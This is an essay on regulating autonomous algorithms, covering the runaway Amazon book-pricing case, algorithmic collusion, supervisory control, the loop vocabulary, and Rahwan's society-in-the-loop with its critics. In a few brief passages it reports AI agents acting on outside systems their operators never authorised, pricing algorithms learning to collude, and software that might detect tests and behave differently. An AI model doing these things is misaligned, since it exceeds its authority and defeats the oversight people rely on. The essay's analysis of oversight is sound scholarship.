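# Regulating autonomous algorithms through openness, accountability and human oversight

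## Algorithms that act on their own and the problem of governing them

An autonomous algorithmic system is software that chooses and carries out actions or decisions without a person approving each one. Such systems set prices in online shops, rank search results, score people who apply for credit or benefits and, in the form of AI agents, work through long tasks on live computers. Most proposals for controlling them rely on some mix of openness, accountability and human oversight.

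In April 2011, a seller on Amazon was asking $23,698,655.93 for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. Two companies were selling the book, each using a pricing program. One program essentially matched the rival's price, while the rival's program always set its price 27% above the first. Prices kept climbing until someone noticed and changed one by hand. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, described the case in a speech in Berlin on 16 March 2017, which Oxera's *When algorithms set prices* (2018) lists as "Algorithms and competition".

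Each round, in which each seller changes its price once, multiplies the price by 1.27, so a book that starts at $100 costs 100 × 1.27ⁿ dollars after n rounds. After 10 rounds it costs about $1,090, which could still be the price of a rare book. After 51 rounds it costs about $19.7 million, and after 52 about $25 million.

The real multipliers were slightly different. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) gives the figures that the biologist Michael Eisen worked out. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook, and some hours later bordeebook reset its own to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product is about 1.268, so the climb from $100 still takes 52 rounds, or a little over seven weeks. Prices spiral upward whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1, so with profnath's multiplier at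 0.9983, a markup of 0.2% by bordeebook would have been enough. Neither seller chose this result, and evidently no one was monitoring the prices.

### What makes such systems hard to govern

At one round a day, anyone who looked at the listing could have caught the error in time. If the software had been set to one round a minute, the same climb would have taken 52 minutes. The practice is also widespread. Levitt, Schöning and colleagues (2017), in *EU antitrust enforcement 2.0*, quote Vestager's figure that two thirds of retailers who track competitors' prices do so with automatic systems, some of which also adjust prices. Most problems at that scale will be much less obvious than a $23 million textbook. A handbook chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law* (2025), cites a study of German petrol stations whose margins rose by 9% after they adopted algorithmic pricing, a change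 no driver would notice at the pump.

Algorithms can also behave in ways that no one specified. The booksellers' price spiral arose only from the combination of their two rules, which neither seller had planned. Profnath's rule alone pushes the price gently down. Learning algorithms take this further, because their programmers supply a goal and the algorithm finds the rule. The same chapter describes an experiment in which Calvano and colleagues let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method of finding by trial and error which action pays best. They systematically arrived at prices well above the competitive level, though usually below what a monopolist would charge, and they punished any competitor that cut its price. No one had programmed them to collude. It is still unclear whether this happens in real markets, where conditions are much messier.

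Outsiders often cannot see how an algorithm works. Eisen could reconstruct both booksellers' pricing rules because each was a single multiplication and the prices were public, which is unusual. USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), issued by the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, gives several reasons why algorithms are opaque. An algorithm may be hard to explain, disclosing it may be expensive or reveal trade secrets, and showing the input data may violate someone's privacy. Only the first of these is a property of the software, so better explanation methods would solve only part of the problem.

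Finally, responsibility is spread across the firm that develops a system, the firm that deploys it, and the employee or contractor who operates it. This quickly causes difficulties in competition cases. Trod and GB, two British firms that sold posters on Amazon, agreed not to undercut each other and set up repricing software to carry out the agreement. Trod put GB on an "ignore list" so that its software would not undercut GB's offers. Employees complained by email when the software did not seem to be working as agreed. The UK competition authority easily found an agreement in this case because people had made one and written about it.

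The American firm RealPage makes software that suggests rents to many landlords, using private data about rents actually charged. Landlords may charge a different rent, but very few do, and they need never have spoken to one another. If separate learning algorithms arrive at high prices on their own, there may be no agreement at all, and *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law* concludes that the EU's ban on restrictive agreements may not cover this.

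Vestager answered that companies "can't escape responsibility for collusion by hiding behind a computer program". The policy is clear enough, but it does not settle which company is responsible, or what that company did wrong, when no one in it intended the outcome. Competition authorities have largely taken the same position since, and OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) reports that many have reaffirmed that existing rules apply to conduct driven by algorithms.

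### Openness, accountability and human oversight

Openness, also called transparency, means making an algorithm's existence, purpose, workings or results available to people outside the organisation that runs it. An organisation can provide one of these without the others, as when a city publishes a list of the algorithms it uses without explaining how they work. Openness only helps if somebody looks at what is disclosed and can act on it, which is why the booksellers' price passed $23 million even though their results were completely open. Openness can also help the wrong people. In 2012 Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website to help drivers, but station owners could read the prices too, and coordination among them raised their margins by 9%.

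An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can question, judge and sanction it. A company that publishes a frank account of its algorithm to readers with no power over it is open but not accountable. A company can also be held accountable while the public learns very little, for example when a regulator questions it in private and fines it.

Human oversight means that assigned people monitor a system and intervene to prevent harm. Someone at either bookseller could have corrected the price on any day of those seven weeks, but the ability to intervene does little to prevent harm if no one is assigned to monitor the system.

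### Supervisory control and the loop

Engineers studied human oversight long before lawyers did. From the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, studied supervisory control, in which a computer runs a machine and a person supervises the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it strictly as an arrangement in which the person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while the computer itself closes the control loop. This means that the computer repeatedly senses the state of the world, acts on it and senses what changed, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

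The supervisor's work runs in a cycle of five steps:

1. plan what the computer should do;
2. instruct it;
3. monitor the execution, with small adjustments;
4. intervene when the automatic controller has to be bypassed;
5. learn from the experience, so as to plan better.

In this cycle, small adjustments happen at short intervals, intervention and new instructions come less often, and learning informs planning over the longest period. The booksellers did the first two steps, skipped the third and were late with the fourth. The price peaked on 18 April, and profnath's fell to $106.23 the next day. Bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much, so someone had corrected the price but left at least one of the two rules behind it running unchanged.

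Sheridan and Hennessy did not think that adding a supervisor makes a system safe. These systems are complex and act partly on their own, so the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in them, and might be unable to take it all in even with full access. They therefore wanted systems designed to present only the information needed for a decision, in the most understandable form, raise an alert when something may need attention, and lay out possible courses of action with their likely results. They also noticed a problem with systems built in layers. What happens at one layer is mostly hidden from the others, which is efficient in normal operation, but when something breaks it makes it very hard for the supervisor to work out what state the system is in.

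An operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts it too little spends the day checking low-level functions and might as well do the job by hand. Too much trust is harder to spot from outside. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators, offered an algorithm for a task, sometimes handed the task over despite readily available evidence that they did it better and faster themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy called the evidence on trust conflicting because they expected novices to distrust a new system.

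Excessive trust in automation is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It may lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a fault because the machine raised no alarm. In *Automation*, a short undated note, Sheridan lists "misplaced trust" and "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation alienates people from their work. Pairing the two seems right, because someone who trusts a machine to handle a task has less reason to feel responsible for it.

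Public debate has adopted a simpler vocabulary, much of it from arguments about weapons. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorts weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

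The terms also apply to civilian systems. A caseworker who must approve each benefit decision is in the loop. A trader who watches a program trade and can halt it is on the loop. The booksellers were out of the loop, at least until April 18. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* defines autonomy as a machine's ability to operate without human supervision. Under this definition, a machine can be autonomous even while someone supervises it.

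The boundaries between having a human in, on and out of the loop are not sharp. The US Defense Department directive that Human Rights Watch and IHRC reviewed uses "semi-autonomous" for roughly the in-the-loop case, but the term covers weapons that engage specific targets or types of targets that an operator has selected. An operator who selects a type of target leaves the choice of the individual target to the machine, so whether the operator is still in the loop depends on which decision is meant. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which argues for meaningful human control of military AI, grants that the phrase has appeal as a simplified way to relate people to automated processes. But it leaves out what the person knows, how long they have to decide and whether they can realistically refuse. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article, advises policymakers to regulate the person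 and machine together as a whole system, instead of carelessly placing a human in the loop and treating the problem as solved.

### From rules for robots to AI agents

Regulation *of* algorithms means laws, rules and policies that bind the people who build and use algorithms, while regulation *by* algorithms means using algorithms to steer or judge other people. The Dutch government was regulating by algorithm when it used a system called SyRI to flag likely welfare cheats, and the court in The Hague that stopped SyRI in 2020 was regulating an algorithm. Companies also regulate by algorithm. Uber sets the fares of all its drivers, and a change in a marketplace's ranking can ruin one seller and enrich another. An algorithm whose decisions set terms for many people's lives is a governing algorithm, whether a state or a company runs it.

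Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from 1942, were fiction and addressed the robots. Later proposals addressed people. South Korea's government proposed a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007, and in 2011 a British research council put forward five principles for those who design, build and use robots. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012. By then the more common worry was software without a body, in lending, hiring and policing, and in January 2017 USACM published seven principles for it:

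- **Awareness:** those who own, build and use a system should know its possible biases and the harm they can do.
- **Access and redress:** regulators should encourage ways for people whom a decision harms to question it and obtain a remedy.
- **Accountability:** institutions answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.
- **Explanation:** institutions are encouraged to explain both the procedure and the particular decision.
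- **Data provenance:** builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data.
- **Auditability:** institutions should record models, data and decisions so that someone can audit them when they suspect harm.
- **Validation and testing:** institutions should test their models rigorously, including for discrimination, and are encouraged to publish the results.

ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) noted that ACM's European policy committee joined in a statement on 25 May 2017. The statement is firmer on accountability than on openness. USACM holds that institutions must answer for decisions they cannot explain, but it only encourages explanation, and it accepts that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming the system can justify limiting access to the data. The seven principles include no call for a person to watch the system while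 it runs, which is more surprising given how often later proposals rely on such oversight.

Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, reviewed proposed ways to make connected devices that act by themselves behave ethically. These included building ethical rules into the device, making its algorithms open to inspection, testing it from outside as a black box, and "algorithmic social contracts", the idea behind Iyad Rahwan's proposal to put society as a whole in the loop. Loke thought no single approach would be enough and suggested combining them to suit the setting.

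The ACM revised its own list of principles in October 2022. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) sets out nine, starting with a new one that designers should have the competence and explicit authorization to build the system. The list now includes human intervention for cases where a system reports low confidence in its output. Deployers are responsible for the entire system in its setting, not just for its parts, and should say under what circumstances they would suspend it. The statement also warns against using openness to make a system look legitimate or to shift responsibility onto someone else. The principles are not binding, and Baeza-Yates and Matthews describe them as meant to start discussion and leave liability to the law.

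Most of these documents deal with algorithms that repeatedly make one kind of decision, such as setting a price, a score or a ranking. Supervising the AI agents in use at the end of 2026 is a different problem. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, which makes it a closed loop in Sheridan's strict sense, but nobody can list its actions in advance. Companies now give agents software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some agents have acted on outside systems that their operators never meant them to touch.

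The loop vocabulary still applies, though it describes how people supervise the software more than the software itself. A programmer who approves every command is in the loop. The same programmer may tire of approving and let the agent run while reading along, which puts them on the loop, and later that day leave the agent to work alone. Where agents work in teams, one may divide up the task and instruct the rest, while the person at the top reads a summary written by another agent. This is the layered system that Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984, with a language model in the middle layer.

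## Society in the loop: the theory and its critics

Both booksellers would have agreed that $23 million was the wrong price for a textbook, so a supervisor could have caught the error just by looking at the price. Many governing algorithms make no such obvious errors. A news feed that starts showing people more of what makes them angry, because they click on it, may please advertisers and divide readers, and the person the company has assigned to watch it has no agreed standard to check it against.

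Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the MIT Media Lab, proposed putting society as a whole in the loop. The people affected by a governing algorithm would negotiate the values it follows, then monitor whether it keeps to them. Ito (2016), who ran the Media Lab at the time, credits Rahwan with the phrase "society in the loop". Rahwan (2017) sets out the idea most fully in *Society-in-the-Loop*, which grew out of an August 2016 essay on Medium. Later authors often date the paper to 2018, when the journal issue came out.

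### From one supervisor to a whole society

Rahwan starts from Sheridan's description of supervisory control and gives two reasons for keeping a person in such a system. First, the person can catch mistakes. If a typing error makes an adult credit applicant look like a child, someone who sees the applicant's photograph may notice. Second, others can hold the person responsible, which gives that person a reason to be careful. Those held responsible could be a drone operator who acts within seconds or the programmers who spend years developing a self-driving car.

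Neither function helps much when people disagree about the goal. A pilot supervising an autopilot can assume that the passengers want to land safely. But when an algorithm steers millions of cars or ranks the news for millions of readers, Rahwan thinks society must also decide how to trade values against each other, such as privacy against security, or one definition of fairness against another. He thinks it must also decide who benefits and who bears the burdens. Driverless cars may make roads safer overall, but engineers can divide that gain between passengers and pedestrians in many ways.

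Rahwan summarizes society in the loop (SITL) as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where HITL stands for human in the loop. In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement, real or imagined, that gives a government the right to rule the people who are party to it. Rahwan keeps the monitoring and correction of ordinary human oversight and adds a way of deciding what the monitors should enforce. The model is democratic government, in which voters, pollsters, campaigners and journalists tell officials what people expect, officials govern, and citizens judge the results and can replace the people in charge. This loop runs at about the speed of legislation, so the public would not vote on individual decisions such as loan applications.

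Ito proposed a more direct approach, in which the public trains the machine. The idea came out of a meeting where some participants suggested letting machines decide bail and parole. A philosopher and several clergy replied that having human judges mattered more to society than getting the correct answer. Ito saw two ways to meet that concern. Human judges could use machines as assistants, though they might overrule the machine when it was right or come to accept everything it recommended. Alternatively, the public could train and audit the machine until people felt that it represented them.

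Ito also hoped that a public with enough control over self-driving cars might accept responsibility for the damage the cars cause, which would help manufacturers with product liability. That would weaken accountability, at least for the victims. An injured pedestrian can sue a manufacturer, but it is unclear how anyone could sue the public unless the state agreed to pay. Rahwan's version avoids this problem because it adds the social contract while keeping a person answerable.

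### Three gaps and the tools for closing them

In the 2016 essay, Rahwan wrote about embedding society's "judgment" in algorithms. He said two things were missing: ways to tell machines what society expects and ways to check that they comply. The article uses the word "values" instead of "judgment" and describes three gaps, with some existing tools for each.

The first gap is in articulating values. Lawyers and ethicists are good at noticing when a system violates a principle, but they often cannot state the principle in a form that an engineer can build. Rahwan lists three tools for this. Value-sensitive design is a family of methods for building people's values into a product during its design. Mass surveys can also collect moral judgments, as the online Moral Machine did, with over 30 million decisions about crash dilemmas at the time. The third tool is software that measures how people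 on social media react when they think an AI system has done something wrong. This seems the weakest of the three, since the people who post about an incident are a small and unusual part of the public.

The second gap is in quantifying and negotiating trade-offs. A car that gives too much priority to its passengers, because they pay for it, shifts risk onto pedestrians. Economists call such harm to third parties a negative externality. Regulators have long experience with such trade-offs. A speed limit of zero would end road accidents but also stop people driving, so regulators look for a balance the public can accept and adjust it over time. A speed limit is a single number, whereas a car's software contains thousands of design choices that may affect who bears the risk, and if the software learns from experience, the balance can shift after the car is sold. To negotiate these trade-offs,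 Rahwan suggests using computational social choice, the study of methods such as voting rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision, and contractarian ethics, which bases rules on what rational people would agree to under fair conditions.

The third gap is verifying compliance. Engineers cannot always describe what their system does in terms that an ethicist or a judge can check, and even "fairness" has several competing mathematical definitions. Rahwan wants outsiders to watch how algorithms behave rather than rely on reading source code. Journalists already do some of this, and professional auditors could send made-up job applications to a hiring algorithm or put a car's software through simulated traffic. They would also have to keep watching the software in real conditions, because it might detect a test and behave differently during it.

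People cannot watch everything, so Rahwan also wants algorithms to watch algorithms, an idea from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), they call such oversight programs "AI Guardians." One type, an interrogator, would investigate why a company's drones keep crashing. Another, a monitor, would check whether a self-driving car is learning to speed by copying human drivers. A guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it guards, just as a circuit breaker is much simpler than the electrical system it reliably protects. The analogy is only partly convincing, because a circuit breaker measures one quantity with a known safe limit. For a news feed, someone would have to choose the quantity and the limit, which brings back the disagreement about goals.

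The Etzionis differ from Rahwan on where the values should come from. They think relying on a community's ethical views is as problematic as asking each user to enter their own preferences. For moral choices that the law leaves open, they propose an "ethics bot" that infers its owner's values from past behaviour and instructs the owner's car or financial software to follow them. This works well enough for deciding how much to give to charity, but in a crash the passenger's values would determine what happens to the pedestrian, which is the externality that Rahwan wants society to negotiate.

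### A contract behind the veil of ignorance

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben sets out a crash rule in enough detail to program. He builds on John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. In the traffic version, the people choosing a rule do not know whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian. Rawls argued that people behind the veil would choose by maximin, picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

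Suppose a car cannot avoid a crash and has only two manoeuvres available:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger's risk of death | Pedestrian's risk of death | Expected deaths | Lowest chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 0.60 | 50% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 0.65 | 65% |

A car following a utilitarian rule that minimises expected deaths chooses A. Under Leben's rule, the car finds the lowest chance of survival for each manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre where that chance is highest, which is B. If two manoeuvres tie, the car compares the next-lowest chances, and if all the chances are equal it chooses at random. Over 1,000 such emergencies, A would kill about 100 passengers and 500 pedestrians, while B would kill about 300 passengers and 350 pedestrians. Leben's rule spreads the risk much more evenly but leads to 50 more deaths.

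Leben gets B by combining the veil of ignorance with Rawls's further assumption that people behind it would use maximin. Without that assumption, a self-interested person who wanted to live and had an equal chance of being the passenger or the pedestrian would choose A, because the risk of death is 30% under A and 32.5% under B. The economist John Harsanyi made this kind of argument in the 1950s, before Rawls's book appeared. Rawls defended maximin partly on the ground that people behind the veil would have no reliable probabilities to work with, but Leben's algorithm uses the car's own probability estimates.

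The loss of life can be much larger. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes and hits them, each has a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance. Everyone else has a 99% chance in either case. Under maximin, the car brakes, because 5% is better than 1%. Braking results in 3.81 expected deaths, against 1.03 for swerving. The car would still brake if there were 40 pedestrians in the road, since maximin compares only the worst-placed individuals and does not count how many people share their position.

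The rule may also reward people for being vulnerable. If the passenger bought a stronger car that raised the chance of surviving a crash into the wall from 1% to 6%, the car would swerve, and the passenger's chance of survival would drop from 99% to 6%. Leben replies that such dilemmas are rare, and that a stronger car protects its owner in all other crashes. That seems right about incentives, though owners might still resent the rule. Some people would also want the car to consider how many years of life each person has left. Leben accepts that engineers could include this, but the car would then need health data about everyone on the street.

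Leben answers the complaint about extra deaths by pointing out that any moral rule, followed consistently, sometimes gives results that seem wrong to people. This is equally true of the utilitarian rule, so it gives no reason to prefer maximin. Leben later defended maximin at book length in *Ethics for Robots*, arguing that we should judge ethics algorithms by how well they solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings.

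Leben's rule is quite useful for Rahwan's purposes because an engineer can build it and an auditor can check whether a car follows it, but nobody has negotiated it. Two philosophers who start from the same veil of ignorance can favour opposite manoeuvres for the car, so somebody still has to decide which philosopher to follow.

### When majority votes go in circles

The obvious alternative is to ask people and count the answers. This can fail even when everyone is well informed and votes honestly. Suppose a benefits agency uses an algorithm to flag possible fraud and can choose among three settings. X catches the most fraud, Y wrongly accuses the fewest people, and Z makes errors at the same rate for every ethnic group. Three groups of equal size rank the settings as follows:

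- The first group prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- The second group prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- The third group prefers Z to X and X to Y.

The first and third groups prefer X to Y, the first and second prefer Y to Z, and the second and third prefer Z to X, each by a majority of two to one. Whichever setting the agency adopts, there is another that two thirds of the voters prefer.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can always meet a short list of seemingly modest conditions, one of which is that no single voter dictates the result. A points system does not help here, because with two points for a first place and one for a second, every setting gets three points.

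Someone has to break the tie, and if the votes are held in sequence, whoever sets the order has great power over the outcome. If the agency puts X against Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y against Z, the final winner is X, and if it starts with Z against X, the final winner is Y. An official who knows the rankings can therefore get any of the three settings adopted by honest majority votes, just by choosing the order.

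It is unclear how often such cycles would arise with real algorithms. They cannot arise when all the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers settings closer to their own ideal point, which may be roughly true of a speed limit. Choices that involve several values can produce cycles, and Rahwan proposed society in the loop for choices of this kind. The groups could also bargain if, for example, one cares much more about this setting than about another decision and is willing to trade. A lottery would be fair too, but few agencies would want to explain to a claimant that they had used one.

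Legislatures face the same problem and still pass laws. People can accept a decision that a majority would have changed, as long as they consider the procedure fair and can reopen the question later. The example therefore does not defeat Rahwan's proposal, but the contract has to specify a procedure before it can specify any values. The example also makes it harder to speak, as Rahwan does, of embedding the "general will" in an algorithm. Rousseau, who made the phrase famous, meant a shared orientation towards the common good, which he distinguished from the sum of private preferences that a poll or voting rule collects.

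### Can the public judge?

Rahwan himself raises an objection from Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who argued in *The Phantom Public* in the 1920s that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". No one can be well informed about every policy question, and an expert in medicine is a layperson in monetary policy. Lippmann thought the public's proper role was to check the use of power, relying on experts and journalists who disagree with one another and explain the dispute in simple terms.

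Rahwan accepts much of this but thinks Lippmann overlooked the public's second role, which is to shape moral norms. He argues that experts alone cannot dictate what a society should value. The facts they supply can change people's values, as happened with exercise and recycling, but people then use those values to judge both the experts and the algorithms. Specialists work out how to achieve what citizens decide is important.

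The answer is reasonable, but the two tasks are harder to separate than it suggests. Many people would endorse the value "protect whoever is in the most danger", but they may feel differently on learning that it nearly quadruples the expected deaths in the four-pedestrian case. To know whether they really hold the value, they need to know what it does in a particular system, which is the technical knowledge Lippmann thought they lacked. Rahwan could reply that it is the experts' job to explain such consequences, and that ordinary people can follow a table with two rows. That is probably right for a crash rule, but much less clear for a ranking algorithm whose effects nobody fully understands.

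Rahwan notes that technology and values change together, as when smartphones changed what people regard as private. An algorithm that ranks news may therefore influence the opinions by which readers judge it. If a feed gradually makes its readers more tolerant of sensational news, they will report growing satisfaction in surveys, and an auditor who checks the feed against current public values will find nothing wrong.

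### Which contract, and who agreed to it?

Lippmann wrote long before governing algorithms, and most of the later objections are to wider ideas than Rahwan's. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, do mention Rahwan by name, though briefly. They say that most writing about AI and social contracts, in which they include Rahwan's, draws on a single philosophical tradition. They compare five theorists, who disagree about what makes authority legitimate:

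- For Thomas Hobbes, it is the power to keep the peace.
- For John Locke, it is the protection of natural rights, with the consent of the governed.
- For Jean-Jacques Rousseau, citizens must be the authors of the laws they obey.
- For Rawls, the test is whether free and equal people would accept the rules under fair conditions.
- For Robert Nozick, authority must respect people's existing entitlements and voluntary agreements.

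The choice among social contract theories has practical consequences. Chung and Schiff point out that a Hobbesian government could defend a policing algorithm solely because it reduces crime, even if it sends officers disproportionately to certain neighbourhoods. A follower of Rousseau would ask whether residents had any part in making the rules, and a follower of Locke would ask whether the police were violating residents' rights.

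Rahwan draws on several traditions without choosing between them, so the criticism does not quite fit him. The article opens with Hobbes, borrows the general will from Rousseau, and recommends Leben's use of Rawls. Not choosing is arguably worse than relying on a single theory, because an algorithm that passes one theory's test may fail another's, and Rahwan gives no way to decide which test should apply.

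Chung and Schiff's more serious point is about consent. They distinguish three kinds. Explicit consent is a clear and deliberate agreement, and public bodies that introduce an algorithm rarely ask for it. Locke inferred tacit consent from people staying in a country and using its roads. Such consent is meaningful only if people could leave, and someone whose government has automated its tax filing, identity checks and welfare payments has no practical way to opt out. Hypothetical consent, which Leben's rule relies on, is what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Nozick rejected it altogether, because nobody is entitled to impose something on you just because you would have agreed to it.

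Marichal (2025), in *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, also describes the use of algorithms as a social contract, but puts more weight on choice. People who scroll through a feed surrender what Marichal calls "curational autonomy", but they could renegotiate the terms. The two accounts fit different algorithms, because leaving a video app is inconvenient, while a person who refuses a welfare algorithm may lose their income.

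Rahwan's best defence against the objection that people have not consented to an algorithmic social contract is that hardly anyone has signed a contract with their government either. The 2016 essay describes modern government as resting on an implicit agreement, and philosophers have mostly treated the contract as a standard for judging governments, without supposing that people ever signed one. This is fair, but citizens of a democracy can vote out a government they never consented to. An algorithmic contract without consent would need an equivalent, and it is hard to say what that would be for an algorithm run by a private company.

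Chung and Schiff propose to combine the traditions. Each public AI system would have a named, legally accountable authority, decisions that affect rights would be reversible, citizens' assemblies would help write the rules, auditors would test for unfair effects, and people would keep a practical alternative to dealing with the system. Each of these measures seems worth having. However, combining the traditions does not settle conflicts between them, as when fairness to the worst off requires overriding somebody's existing entitlements. Chung and Schiff would also regularly measure whether the people affected consider the system legitimate. This is useful to know, but good publicity could improve the results as much as good conduct.

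### Objections to public participation

Other critics dispute the idea that involving more people makes AI more democratic. Mona Sloane and colleagues make this objection in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) reports that Sloane's group warns of "participation-washing", in which developers involve a community in ways that exploit it. Rahwan's own examples of humans in the loop include workers who label training images and email users who mark messages as spam. These people take part in the system but have no say over its purpose. Rahwan distinguishes this kind of help from oversight, but a company that wanted to look democratic could easily blur the difference.

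Maas and Moreno Inglés, who count Rahwan among the supporters of participatory AI, measure participation using Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizens' involvement in public decisions. On the lowest rungs, officials merely educate or manipulate people. In the middle, they consult people but need not act on the answers. Citizens share or control the decision only near the top. A survey about crash dilemmas sits in the middle, even if millions of people answer it, unless somebody has to follow the results. Maas and Moreno Inglés think real power would often have to include the power to refuse a system before anyone builds it, an option that participants seldom get. Rahwan writes of programming, debugging and monitoring the algorithmic contract, none of which involves deciding whether to have an algorithm.

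Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, is more sceptical of participation itself. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Broad participation costs a lot of time and money, and may lead to worse decisions.
2. These costs are justified where power is coercive, where its effects are pervasive, or where people are bound together in a cooperative scheme.
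3. AI does not create these conditions. Where it coerces, as in courts or public administration, the institution was coercive already, and pervasive effects come from the underlying social structures.
4. So the call for participation in AI rests on weak grounds.

Himmelreich also argues that participation would duplicate existing forms of governance and is the wrong remedy for injustice. The conclusion is less anti-democratic than the title suggests, since Himmelreich favours deliberative governance of AI and denies only that more participation is always better.

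Maas and Moreno Inglés mainly attack the third step. They argue that AI is now so built into medicine, finance and the courts that people cannot opt out of it, and that in this broader sense it does coerce them. They also deny that we can separate the effects of an algorithm from those of the society around it, since designers build values into a system, for instance when they choose a definition of fairness. The second point is good, but the first may apply too widely. People cannot opt out of the electricity grid either, and most are content to leave its design to engineers under a public regulator, which is close to the arrangement Himmelreich wants.

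This argument applies less to Rahwan than to people who want public involvement in AI generally, because he proposes society in the loop only for algorithms with broad effects on society. A state that scores benefit claimants is clearly exercising coercive power, so the burden of participation would be acceptable under Himmelreich's second step. The objection about duplication still applies, since a legislature already oversees the benefits agency.

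The dispute over democratising AI continues, partly because people use "democratisation" to mean different things. In *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann and colleagues identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues complain that technology companies use the language of democracy without considering how to ensure collective governance.

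### Regulation as an engineering problem

Rahwan also builds on the work of the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who coined the term "algorithmic regulation" for government that works like a well-run software service. O'Reilly set four conditions for its success. The regulator must understand the desired outcome deeply, measure in real time whether it is achieving that outcome, use rules that adjust to new data, and periodically check in more depth whether the rules are correct. A central bank that moves interest rates to keep inflation near a target comes fairly close to meeting these conditions.

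The writer Evgeny Morozov attacked this idea in a 2014 Observer essay, *The Rise of Data and the Death of Politics*. Morozov was criticizing O'Reilly, since Rahwan had not yet published on society in the loop. Morozov objected that O'Reilly takes the desired outcome as given, when much of politics consists of arguing about it. Morozov also argued that a system of constant measurement and adjustment manages the effects of social problems and leaves their causes alone. For example, a fraud-detection algorithm can get better at catching claimants who misreport their income without anyone asking whether the forms are too confusing to fill in correctly.

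Rahwan accepts O'Reilly's four conditions but adds that identifying and negotiating the outcome is itself a hard problem, and that checking the algorithm is a social task as well as a technical one. This largely answers the first complaint, since Rahwan adds a social contract to the loop so that the outcome can be negotiated. It does less to answer the second. Rahwan wants to evaluate AI against "quantifiable human values", and anything that people cannot express as a measure is likely never to reach the engineers. For example, the clergy at Ito's meeting felt that a human being ought to pass judgment on another human being, and no improvement in the machine's accuracy would meet that objection. *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) finds a similar fault in current AI governance generally, which tends to deny that the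 issue is political and to take a "technocratic shortcut".

### Who convenes the contract and who enforces it

Somebody has to invite the parties, choose the options, set the order of voting and decide when the discussion is over. As in the fraud-scoring example, these choices can determine the result. Rahwan says that society in the loop requires government regulation and industry standards that represent the public's expectations, and matching oversight, but does not name a body that would run the process.

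If the company that runs the algorithm also runs the public negotiation over it, the company can leave its own business model out of the discussion. A government is the more natural choice, and it already plays this role for speed limits. But a government has its own interest when the algorithm belongs to its police force or benefits agency, and its authority ends at the border. A news feed may have users in a hundred countries that disagree about free speech, and a car may run the same software wherever it is sold. Chung and Schiff suggest combining local participation, national accountability and transnational ethics councils, but say little about what happens when these conflict.

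The Etzionis' answer is much simpler. One of them, quoted in R Street Institute's *Experts*, says of self-driving cars that "the legislature decides", because it reflects our values and already regulates 90% of the behaviour we care about. This may well be enough for national matters such as road safety. If so, society in the loop becomes a list of what a legislature needs to do its job: clear statements of what people want, figures on who is made worse off, and auditors who can find out what the software does. Rahwan would probably not object, since he describes modern democracies as societies in the loop already, at least in theory.

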